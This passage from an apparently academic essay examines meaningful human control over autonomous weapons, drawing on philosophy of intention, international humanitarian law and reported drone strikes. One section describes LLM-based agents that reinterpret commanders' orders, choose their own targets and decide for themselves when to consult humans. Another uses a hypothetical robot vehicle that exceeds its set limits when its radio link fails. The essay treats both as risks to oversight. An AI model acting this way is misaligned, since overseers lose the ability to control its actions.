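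Only Amoroso and Tamburrini clearly make manual control the normal case, and even they accept a supervisor with a veto for missile defense. ICRAC and the ICRC want someone to be able to intervene, which isn't manual control because a supervisor who can stop a weapon may never do so. Roff and Moyes require a human action for each attack but not for each shot. Horowitz and Scharre's standard can be met by a good decision before launch together with limits on what the weapon will do. In her essay after the Vienna conference, Roff said that meaningful human control had never been a demand for people to control weapons physically. That is true of her own work and Article 36's, but some later advocates ask for something close to it.

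Article 36 and Roff and Moyes treat control as a means of achieving what the commander intends and of applying the law, and they explicitly ask for judgment. The American charge that a focus on control directs attention to how people operate a weapon, and away from whether force carries out their intentions, is therefore mostly wrong about them. Even Amoroso and Tamburrini don't want manual control for its own sake, since they derive it from three purposes. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), comes closest to treating control as an end in itself. It argues on moral grounds that humans should hold the power to decide on force because they have reason and "prudential judgment", but this is a reason for humans to make the decision, not to operate the weapon.

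The charge does apply to some arguments in the wider debate. In the same essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff criticized people who prefer older weapons because a human pushes a button or pulls a trigger. She pointed out that an unguided bomb or mortar might do more harm than a more accurate system with less human involvement. Governments that judged the two only by how directly a person operates them might choose the one that kills more civilians.

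The United States is also right that no single level of involvement suits every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree, and they propose different levels for missile defense and for loitering munitions. They disagree with the United States about who may relax the standard. American policy lets each state decide what is appropriate, while their proposal requires a state to get the agreement of others before going below level 2. A government could accept the American point about flexibility and still prefer Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule because it doesn't trust other governments to set their own standards.

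The ICRC objects to the intention account itself. In a 2019 paper that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, it wrote that using autonomy to "effectuate the intention of commanders" doesn't adequately capture the human control that the law requires. It made the same criticism of the idea that control in the "wider loop" of planning is enough. Whether the ICRC is right depends on what the law requires for each attack, but it had clearly considered the American alternative and didn't reject it because it confused human control with manual control.

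### Are "control" and "judgment" the same standard?

In December 2016 Roff argued that "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" amount to the same thing. According to her later summary, she began with the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which says that the duties of distinction and proportionality bind persons, not weapons. Supporters of meaningful human control agree. Roff then argued that these duties require commanders to make some things happen and prevent others, which American doctrine already calls "positive control" (the assurance that forces carry out authoritative instructions) and "negative control" (the prevention of unauthorized use). Neither requires manual control of the weapon. Commanders constantly delegate tasks, so for Roff the question is which tasks they may delegate to an autonomous weapon.

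This persuasively explains what the two phrases have in common. Scharre (2017) similarly told UN delegates that the choice of term matters less than the reasons for involving humans. But people who share those reasons can still judge particular weapons differently.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy six mobile radars scattered across a desert 100 km wide. Her staff have watched the desert for a week and seen no civilians. She sends an autonomous aircraft with six missiles to search for twelve hours and attack each radar it finds, without contacting her. The aircraft has passed its tests, and she understands it well.

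An American reviewer could easily find that she exercised appropriate judgment. She decided what, where and when to attack, the targets are easy to recognize, and the risk to civilians is low. But she fails Roff and Moyes's standard, because once the aircraft has destroyed one radar, it attacks another without a human order. She could call all six strikes a single attack, but they might be 80 km and ten hours apart, and Roff and Moyes wanted to prevent people from stretching the word "attack" in this way.

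Roff could reply that the reviewer has misunderstood "appropriate". If the law requires a human judgment about each attack, then a commander who makes one judgment for six attacks hasn't exercised appropriate judgment either. She seems to interpret the American phrase strictly in her 2016 paper. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), her paper concluded that leaving legal decisions to humans seriously limits the use of autonomous weapons, and that weapons capable of learning are unacceptable.

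But the United States doesn't interpret its own phrase that way. Its delegation argued in 2019 that a commander can lawfully activate a weapon without expressly intending to strike any specific target, and the directive doesn't require the commander to approve the second strike separately from the first. Roff has shown only that the two standards would coincide if the United States accepted her reading of the law.

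Anyone who meets Roff and Moyes's standard has probably also exercised appropriate judgment, because their standard requires informed human judgment about each attack. But someone can exercise appropriate judgment without meeting their standard, as the commander in the desert did. She thought carefully about the whole operation but never made a separate decision about the second radar.

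## Can a weapon carry out a person's intention when nobody is watching it?

The commander who sent an autonomous aircraft across the desert to destroy six radars never decided separately about the second one, yet it would be odd to say that she didn't mean to destroy it. Whether her intention covered that radar depends on what an intention is about, a question philosophers were arguing over long before the current debate about autonomous weapons.

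### What the commander intends

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. His single action is then intentional as "sawing a plank" but not as "sawing Smith's plank". One test is to ask him why he is sawing Smith's plank. If he replies that he didn't know it was Smith's, he wasn't sawing Smith's plank intentionally.

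Suppose the munition in the radar hunt dives into a truck-mounted radar parked behind a barn. If asked why she destroyed an enemy radar, the commander can answer that it threatened her side's aircraft. If asked why she destroyed the truck behind the barn, she can only say she didn't know it was there. She intended to destroy any enemy radar in the area, but she had no intention about this truck in particular.

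Intentions this general are common. Someone who goes out to buy a newspaper rarely has a particular copy in mind, and she has done what she intended whichever copy she buys. So the strike can carry out the commander's intention even though she had no particular radar in mind.

The shopper picks the copy herself, though, while the commander leaves the munition to select which radars to attack, in what order, when during the two hours and from what direction. She may not care much about these choices, but she cares a great deal about whether the thing it has found is an enemy air-defense radar, and she leaves the munition to determine that too. Because it can't apply her description, it applies the target profile, which engineers wrote in the hope that the same objects would fit both.

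When the profile and her description pick out different targets, her description determines what counts as a mistake. Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list. If the list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he can't correct the error by changing the list. Similarly, an engineer can't defend a strike on an airport's weather radar by saying that the signal matched the profile, because that would make the profile the standard instead of her description.

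Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes an arrow with stabilizers that return it to the path the archer chose. No human controls this arrow in flight, she says, but it operates "in abidance with human intent". That seems right, but the archer picked the target, and the arrow only has to reach it. A weapon that also finds the target needs some closer connection to the person who released it, and philosophers disagree about what that connection is.

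### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. The process that led her to act must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason to do otherwise would usually have changed what she did. The process must also be her own, which roughly means that she knows it affects the world and that others may hold her to account for it. An agoraphobic who can't make himself go outside to rescue someone lacks guidance control, because his phobia stops him even though he recognizes a reason to go. But someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she chose to rely on the coin.

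Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that such a process can include machines as well as a brain. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into two conditions, tracking and tracing, for meaningful human control.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect. Whether it responds in this sense depends on what it would have done if the facts had been different, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, one program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore not enough for tracking, because the system may be responding to a feature that only happens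 to accompany the one people care about.

Tracing requires that the system's behavior lead back to at least one designer or user who properly understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. The standard example is a drunk driver who can no longer control his car but is responsible for the crash because he earlier decided to drink. Before depending on an automated system, a pilot likewise has a duty to check that it will let him do what he ought to do, and the system's designers have a duty to make that check possible.

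The commander in the radar hunt meets the tracing condition because she knows the target profile, has studied the area, and accepts that she will have to answer for the attack. If the engineers had concealed from her that the profile also matches weather radars, a strike on the airport would trace back to them instead of her.

Tracking is harder to assess, because the answer changes at the moment of launch.

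| Would the attack change if... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| the radars stopped transmitting? | Yes, she could wait | Yes, the munition would find nothing to match |
| the signal came from a weather radar? | Yes, she could move the boundary | Only if that signal didn't match the profile |
| refugees were passing the radar? | Yes, she could wait | No |
| a cease-fire took effect? | Yes, she could cancel the launch | No |

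Until launch, the commander and the munition can together respond to all four changes, provided she hears about them. After launch, only the munition can respond, and it responds to little besides the signal.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory also allows a system to be under meaningful human control if it tracks the reasons of designers, legislators or other people in the chain rather than those of the commander. Suppose engineers build a munition that won't attack within 500 meters of a hospital, and a commander who wants to hit a radar beside a hospital can't override it. On this theory the munition may well be under human control, even though it frustrates the commander's intention. The American account, by contrast, is about the intentions of commanders and operators.

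Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons were likely to fail the tracking condition because they can't follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to every morally relevant feature of their surroundings. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood thinks this condition is too demanding. He imagines an office thermostat that he can set only in the morning. One day, when setting it, he forgets that a visiting colleague may fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat tracks none of his moral reasons for keeping the room warm, but he still controls it and is at fault. He adds that international law doesn't require a weapon to track reasons.

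The thermostat example shows that someone can be responsible for what a device does even when it doesn't respond to his reasons. The tracing condition already explains this, because the forgetful host could have thought of his colleague in the morning. The objection is stronger against applying the tracking condition to the device alone. A bullet responds to no reasons once it leaves the barrel, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody controls the rifle.

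A defender can reply that the tracking condition applies to the person and the weapon together, which fits how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the system. A rifle then meets the condition easily, because hardly anything relevant can change in the second before the bullet lands. The radar munition leaves up to two hours in which the commander might find a reason to stop, and it can respond to almost none of the reasons she is likely to find. On this reading, tracking is a matter of degree. The same munition would track her reasons fairly well in an empty desert and badly over a busy road, which seems right.

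### Limits set beforehand

Wood's own account distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has already decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which make part of the decision for her. To use a will-extending system, she has to know it well enough to foresee, within reason, what it will do, and she has to know how to restrict it so that fewer outcomes are possible.

Some restrictions are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a multistory building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Other restrictions concern where and when people use the weapon. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that senses shape, engine noise and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farms, or send it out only at night, when farmers are asleep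 and enemy tanks may still be moving. They could also adjust the target profile, for example by adding a camera and requiring a match from every sensor before the weapon attacks, or by switching off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration.

None of this lets anyone watch or stop the weapon, but Wood argues that it doesn't have to. Borrowing a distinction from Sean Welsh, he says people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules the weapon follows, but not necessarily in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. If a soldier wants to destroy every armored vehicle in a grid square and sends a weapon that can do it, each vehicle it hits is hit because he willed it. Wood holds that the soldier controlled the weapon even if it hits a bulldozer by mistake, provided he knew this might happen and took precautions.

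The radar hunt is a good example of will-extending use because the commander set the limits and knows what the munition tends to misidentify. If she didn't know that it tends to misidentify weather radars, she wouldn't meet Wood's condition, however carefully she had drawn the boundary.

Wood's main examples of will-offloading are decision-support systems, which only make recommendations. He thinks people who just defer to such a system aren't meaningfully controlling anything, even though they make every final choice. So on his account, an officer who approves each strike by reflex has less control than a commander who thinks carefully and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall. This provides the kind of argument the American delegation needed for a similar claim in 2018.

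But whether a system extends someone's will depends on both what it is and how she uses it. If the commander accepts a search area from her planning software after only a glance, the munition will carry out a decision that she left to the software. Wood accepts part of this, since he says that not every decision-support system is will-offloading and that design and training make a difference. So inspecting a weapon alone cannot show that its use will extend anyone's will.

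A bigger problem is that Wood's account makes control very easy to have. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful human control over it but exercises that control with gross negligence. If so, we learn very little about whether anyone should have fired a weapon from knowing that it was under meaningful human control. Wood would probably agree, because he says that his argument isn't a positive case for autonomous weapons and that other ethical and legal principles may rule some of them out. He concludes only that a weapon can be under human control without live oversight. That seems correct, but a critic can accept it and still want the munition to have a radio link.

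The account also has trouble with changes of mind. In the cease-fire case, the munition extends the will the commander had at 10:00, but by 11:15 she wants the opposite. Wood points out that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and says that people will probably have to take more extensive precautions as the time between release and impact grows. But only a radio link or a much shorter search would have helped here.

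### Orders to a subordinate

Commanders have always relied on people they couldn't watch, so it is natural to model a person's relation to an autonomous weapon on an officer's relation to her subordinates. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) introduced the title phrase for a version of this idea. She argues that command secures responsibility for how people use a technology without requiring constant direct control.

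Devitt models the order on the advance care directive used in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an "advance control directive", a commander would state what an autonomous system may and may not do while nobody can reach it. The commander must be free from coercion and manipulation, know the relevant facts, and be capable of the task. A patient's directive carries less weight if it was signed after one hurried conversation, and Devitt thinks the same should be true of a directive from a commander who saw only partial information.

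The commander would prepare by working with lawyers, engineers and other experts in simulations that run at a speed people can follow. The simulations would slow down a cyber defense that acts in milliseconds and speed up an underwater patrol on which almost nothing happens for weeks. The finished directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what records the system must keep.

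In the radar hunt, writing such a directive might help the commander more than having one. Suppose the simulation shows that half of the likely radar positions are close enough to the road for the blast to hit passing cars. She might then move the boundary or choose a smaller warhead. But she can't simply write "don't attack if refugees are nearby", because the munition can't detect refugees.

Devitt raises the best objection herself. Doctors have used advance care directives for decades, but she reports much evidence that they have little connection to outcomes that matter. Patients find it very hard to foresee their situation in enough detail, and the situation changes quickly. She warns that people who want to send autonomous systems into war should take this evidence seriously. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to the few functions for which planning works.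 This reply is fair for a torpedo aimed at a warship, one of her own examples, but weaker for a munition over a road.

The comparison with medicine is also flawed because a patient who signs a directive decides what may happen to her own body, while a commander decides what may happen to strangers. Devitt responds to the related worry that commanders don't put themselves at risk by saying that they risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. But even if a commander suffers for her mistake, the people in the village didn't consent to her decision.

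Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a bolder proposal. They draw on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army and that many Western armies now say they follow. The commander states the mission's purpose, the result she wants and the limits, and leaves the method to her subordinates. She expects them to show "disciplined initiative", which means departing from the plan when it no longer serves its purpose, but staying within her intent. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to give machines orders of this kind. A machine could even split its task into parts and delegate them to other machines.

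They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it in ordinary language to stay hidden rather than hurry, and to send her a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7%, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because its orders were to save the soldier's life without much delay. Partway along, the message arrives and the commander approves.

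Most people would be glad that the vehicle kept going. But suppose a munition that may exceed its limits in the same way finds a radar two kilometers outside its area just as the radio fails. Attacking the radar would serve the commander's purpose, but she may have drawn the boundary there because of a town, and she can't undo the strike by withholding approval afterward. The limits the vehicle exceeded to save a life were there to protect the mission, while limits on an attack often protect people who have nothing to do with the mission. Those people have very little protection if the weapon may relax its limits.

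A human lieutenant might also cross the boundary, and armies accept that risk because they trust lieutenants. The officer and the lieutenant have trained together, he can guess why she set the boundary where she did, and he knows he may face a court if he kills civilians. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines, but they think a commander's confidence in a reliable system can take its place. That may be enough for predictable tasks. But commanders value initiative mainly in situations that nobody predicted, and a system's test record is a poor guide to how it will behave in them.

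The radar munition couldn't take an order of this kind because it can't work out what the commander wants from a statement of her purpose. Hepworth and colleagues also say that a machine with only a few possible actions would be of little use to a commander. Their proposal requires a machine that can interpret an order, while Devitt's directive requires only one that can follow it.

### "Everything will be dead"

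In an interview published by *New Scientist* in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the company hasn't repeated the trial, which used a setting called "Terminator Mode". Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones had no video feed or other link, so nobody could see what they saw.

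The main source for the account is a man who sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and treats the account as unconfirmed. If the account is true, the attack would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat.

Whatever happened in the field, the quotation describes an extremely general intention. By the standard of fidelity alone, it is also a remarkably successful one. If someone intends everything in an area to die, no death in that area can be an unintended engagement. A soldier who was trying to surrender, a medic and a farmer looking for his dog would all fall under the description. ("Everything" presumably means every person or vehicle that the software could recognize, but that hardly narrows it.)

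Anscombe's question helps to show what is wrong with the drone attack. If we ask the commander who attacked the radar why she wanted that particular one destroyed, she can say that it was an enemy radar. Her description of the target also gives her reason for attacking it. If we ask why a particular man in the field had to die, "because he was in the field" is a reason only if the people who launched the drones had good grounds to believe that, for as long as the drones were searching, everyone in the field would be an enemy soldier who was still fighting.

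This suggests a rough limit on how general an intention can be. A person can intend to attack anything that fits a description if fitting it is a reason to attack, or if she has good evidence that whatever fits it will also fit a narrower description that gives such a reason. The radar commander relies mainly on the category, and whoever launched the drones near Bakhmut relied almost entirely on the place and time. They may have judged these well. A field on the front line may have held only Russian soldiers for months, and gunners who shell a trench also intend to kill whoever is in it. But in that case all the human judgment went into choosing the field, and the published accounts don't include how anyone chose it.

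The philosophical theories disagree about this case. The drones fail the tracking condition because they would have attacked a surrendering soldier as readily as a fighting one. They may pass the tracing condition, since the maker seems to have fully understood what they would do. On Wood's account, they look like a very predictable will-extending system. He could still condemn the attack as indiscriminate if the users had poor grounds for believing that only enemy soldiers were there, but he could not condemn it for a lack of control.

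Even a narrow intention can go badly wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts an attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, in which a Russian drone with no link to an operator was searching for propane tanks at a gas station. It failed to clear a building, exploded near sheltering civilians and killed three. He asks who intended those deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But selecting a category can't be what went wrong, because the commander in the radar hunt did the same, as does anyone who lays anti-tank mines. On his account, the operators described their target quite precisely, and the drone didn't reach it. Criminal law usually requires intent, so whether anyone is responsible for such deaths is a separate question.

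### When the machine interprets the order

In the radar hunt and in both drone attacks, people decided what the weapon should look for. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) considers machines that would decide this themselves. These machines are agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it, uses other software and sensors, checks the results and tries again.

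Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that combine battlefield data and coordinate forces, not agents inside a munition. She admits it's unclear how far armed forces have got with them. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. She thinks language models are the obvious way to build it.

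Suppose our commander tells such an agent to keep an air route over a valley open until noon. The agent has to work out what threatens the route. It might choose air-defense radars, and it might add the missile launchers the radars guide, the generator that powers them, the bridge their fuel trucks cross, and a man on a roof who seems to be reporting aircraft by telephone. Each choice is a plausible way to do what she asked. If the agent can also direct armed drones, it may kill the man before she learns that it had chosen him as a target.

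If we ask the commander why she killed the man on the roof, she will say she didn't know they were attacking people on roofs. Her purpose helps explain the strike, but she intended nothing more specific than "keeping the route open". A munition with a target profile checks whether an object fits a description that people wrote and could inspect before launch, whereas an agent with an order writes the description itself, after the commander has stopped giving instructions. This is what Davidovic means by saying that agents "re-conceptualize" human intent.

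Interpretation is one of four features that she thinks make these agents both useful and dangerous. Another is initiative. A conventional system asks for human input at points its designers fixed, such as when its confidence falls below 90%, while an agent can decide when to ask. Even if the designers write a rule for this, the language model may have to interpret it. The third feature is that agents break goals into smaller goals and reorder them as the situation changes. The fourth is memory. An agent that once misjudged a vehicle's color in the shade of a tree might accept a less certain identification the next time. It may therefore respond differently to two situations that look the same to its commander, who can't easily tell whether the agent has made a mistake or is using information the commander lacks.

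The contrast with a target profile isn't absolute, because engineers can train a neural network to recognize tanks from thousands of images without anyone being able to say exactly what its profile is. But a person still chose what the network should recognize, and testers can measure how often it does so correctly. Nobody can compile a list of correct answers to "what threatens the air route?", because the answer depends on how much danger the commander will accept and whom she is willing to harm. Davidovic herself thinks that human control can still reduce the risks of weapons that use AI only to recognize objects, so her argument does little to change the assessment of the radar munition.

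She proposes that human judgment must, at a minimum, be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. So she isn't satisfied when a person makes the final decision on targets that an agent has prepared. She compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left a solid alibi out of the file. The officer's choice of evidence explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

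The comparison with a prosecutor is a good one, but it supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Davidovic's. Commanders have always worked from files that other people put together, and a prosecutor who can demand the complete file, and has time to read it, does more than sign it. Davidovic replies that agents process far too much data for people to follow in real time, so only another machine could supervise them. This is convincing for a thousand targets in a day, but less so for two or three, when a reviewer could look at the original images herself.

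Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine that can work out what its commander wants makes real command possible. Davidovic argues that this ability removes human judgment from the part of the process where it matters most. The comparison with a human subordinate favors Davidovic's view, because judgment passes from one person to another when a lieutenant interprets an order, but no person makes that judgment when an agent interprets it.

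The tracking condition favors the opposite view. A munition that could recognize a column of refugees and hold its fire would respond to more of the commander's reasons than one that recognizes only a signal. But it would have to judge how many refugees, and how near, should stop it from firing. More generally, the better a weapon responds to reasons that nobody spelled out in advance, the more it has to interpret.

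Davidovic recommends building some parts of these systems so that the language model can't reinterpret them. One possible compromise is for a commander to fix the target type, boundary and time limit in this way, and let the software use its own interpretation of her wishes only to call off an attack. Every strike would then still fit a description she had written. The enemy could respond by parking its radars next to buses, and a munition that called off attacks too readily would leave her aircraft exposed. But she could find out in testing how often it calls off attacks, and decide before launch whether that rate is acceptable.

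## Does the law require a human judgment about each attack, and when must it be made?

No rule of international humanitarian law expressly requires a person to judge each strike. Lawyers argue the question mainly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take, and the dispute is largely about how far in advance a person can take them.

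### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 assigns the duties of verification and proportionality to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target and, as far as feasible, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

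When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry these duties. Most states now take a wider view. Sari reports that the British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. The commander in the radar hunt clearly has that discretion. The engineers who wrote the target profile years earlier probably don't have these duties, since they neither planned this attack nor decided on it.

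"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. A commander may consider the risk to her own scouts, for example. The drafters rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets are military, so a commander who did everything feasible hasn't broken this rule just because the target turned out to be civilian. States disagree about how sure she has to be. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation.

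Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. In the radar hunt, the commander does the third task before launch, when she decides that enemy air-defense radars are lawful targets. The munition does the fourth, and some of the first two, when it picks up a signal and compares it with the profile.

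Several military powers have not joined the Protocol, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. Customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as legally required, still binds them. An ICRC casebook matches the duties in Article 57 with Rules 15 to 21 of the ICRC's study of customary law, and Rule 19 covers canceling an attack. The customary rules address "each party to the conflict" rather than those who plan or decide. The argument that only humans can "plan or decide" is therefore weaker against a state outside the Protocol, though the United States agrees that humans must ensure compliance.

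### What counts as one attack

Under the Protocol, any violent act against the enemy is an attack, even a defensive one. The definition doesn't specify where one attack ends and the next begins. This matters for the aircraft that a commander sends across a desert with six missiles to find six radars. If the whole flight is one attack, one judgment before takeoff may be enough. If each strike is a separate attack, the duties apply to each, and a single judgment is enough only if it satisfies them for all six.

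A 2019 policy note by Article 36 reported that most commentators think one attack can include several uses of force and several targets. In the same year, the United States wrote that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. The opposite extreme is to treat each firing as a separate attack, which the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, thinks would practically rule out autonomous weapons.

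ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a position between these. It treats each selection and engagement of a specific target as a separate attack, but one that begins when a person activates the weapon. The desert flight would then be six attacks, all beginning at takeoff. The ICRC reasons that humans have to make the legal assessments and, with an autonomous weapon, can make them only before activation. It compares this with the law on mines, where several rules that usually apply to attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

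So counting strikes separately doesn't by itself require a person to make a new decision before each one. Roff and Moyes do require that, but the ICRC would let the commander assess all six strikes in one sitting, provided she actually assesses each one.

How we count attacks also affects proportionality. Suppose that destroying one radar achieves little, because the other five cover the gap, but destroying all six opens a route for aircraft. A strike on the third radar has a small military advantage if we judge it alone, but a large one as part of the whole. France, Germany, Britain and several other states say that we should judge the advantage of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that work together, and gives the example of a group of loitering weapons sent against an air-defense system. It adds that the whole must still be a finite event with defined limits.

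A commander who counts the advantage of all six strikes should presumably also count the civilian harm from all six. Otherwise the commander could weigh the entire advantage against the harm from each strike separately, and use the same open air route to justify civilian deaths six times.

### The permissive reading

In a 2017 working paper posted by the Department of Defense, the United States argued that the law doesn't require a weapon to make legal determinations. The law has never required a homing missile to determine whether its target is a military objective. The person who fires the missile must use it in a discriminate and proportionate way, and the same duty applies to a person who uses a weapon that selects its own targets. In 2024 the United States repeated that what matters for the law is how people use a weapon "and what they expect it to do".

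The United States gave two examples in its 2018 paper of lawful ways to use a simple machine. In the first, people confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. This resembles shelling the complex with artillery, which also doesn't require knowing which building each shell will hit. In the second, the weapon searches for a signature specific to military equipment, such as radio frequencies generally not found in nature or civilian objects.

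The area example helps only when the area is a military objective. A headquarters complex can be one, but a ten-by-ten-kilometer stretch of farmland with a public road doesn't become one just because the enemy has hidden some radars in it. According to Sari, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber rejected a similar argument from the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, who defended attacks by pointing to the character of the zones where they took place. The judges held that the distinction between military and civilian had to be made case by case.

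The signature example fits the radar hunt much better. Sari points out that Israel's Harpy, a real weapon of this kind, identifies its target by the feature that defines the category. Emitting a hostile radar signal is what makes an object a hostile radar in operation. A weapon that recognizes artillery by its shape relies on a feature that other vehicles may share. But the radar signal only identifies the object and carries no information about who is standing next to it, so the example addresses only distinction, and the commander still has to judge proportionality.

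Tim McFarland, writing on a blog run by the ICRC (which doesn't endorse its contributors' views), defends the permissive reading by arguing that a weapon's behavior comes from the people who write its software, including any procedure by which it learns. He concludes that autonomous control is a form of human control. In his view, an attacker deciding whether to use such a weapon is choosing between a decision that a person makes at the time and a decision process that people specified earlier. Attackers could then sometimes meet their duties under Article 57 by relying on the weapon, but at other times would need a great deal of direct human involvement.

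McFarland is right that the munition has no will of its own when it dives, but his argument shows only that people made decisions beforehand. The programmers decided which signals count as a match, without knowing about this road or the villages along it, and the commander decided to launch, without seeing the radar. It's possible that neither considered whether a strike at this place would kill too many civilians. Article 36's note similarly objects that the law is concerned with the reasons of commanders, not those of sensor technicians or program designers, and that commanders shouldn't bind themselves in advance with an algorithm. McFarland can reply that a commander who launches without considering the road has failed in her duty, whatever the weapon. That seems right, and it means that knowing people wrote the software isn't enough to tell whether she has complied.

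Jensen (2020) makes a bolder argument in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He reads Article 57 as requiring that an analysis be completed, but not that a human complete it. He thinks machines may in the future do the analysis as well as people or better. In the American argument, by contrast, people make the legal judgments and the machine needn't make any. Jensen's reading would support the use of a weapon that could weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The radar munition can't do this, so whoever launches it has to rely on the American argument.

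### The restrictive reading

The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody can do so after the weapon is activated, the commander must assess beforehand every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. She must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints, because each extra kilometer, hour or strike adds outcomes to consider.

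Proportionality judgments go out of date particularly easily because both the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage can change. Civilians may arrive, or the advantage may shrink, for instance if the commander wanted the radars destroyed to protect an air raid that ended an hour ago. This is the legal argument behind the ICRC's call for supervision and for limits on area and duration. The ICRC also wants to limit the number of strikes and keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. The ICRC (2022) said that one purpose of the limits is to enable judgment "in relation to a specific attack".

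These limits are proposals for a new treaty. The ICRC says they are grounded in existing law but acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law already contains. No current rule sets a number of minutes after which an advance judgment expires. A 2021 study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, which Sari cites, treated how long such a judgment lasts and whether anyone has to keep it current as open questions.

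How early the judgment can be made must depend partly on the evidence behind it. A drone photograph of an empty road is out of date within minutes, but a month of traffic counts may stay valid for weeks because it describes how often vehicles pass rather than where they are now. If a commander launches a weapon that will search for two hours, a judgment based on the photograph will be out of date before the search ends, while one based on the traffic counts may not be.

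Sari thinks the ICRC has misunderstood the duty to verify. The duty concerns the specific object that will be hit, and at launch there is no such object yet. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a truck. He concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty at activation. If machines also may never perform any part of a legal assessment, then all autonomous weapons are illegal, which the ICRC doesn't believe. Sari instead accepts that the machine may carry out part of the verification, while the people remain bound by the duty.

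The ICRC could answer that a judgment about everything in a category covers each member of it. If the commander has good grounds to believe that anything emitting this signal in this area will be an enemy radar, she has good grounds to believe that the emitter the munition finds will be one. This answer is good but limited, because her grounds consist largely of the munition's test record. She is relying on the machine to tell this radar from other things, much as she might rely on a scout, which is close to Sari's view.

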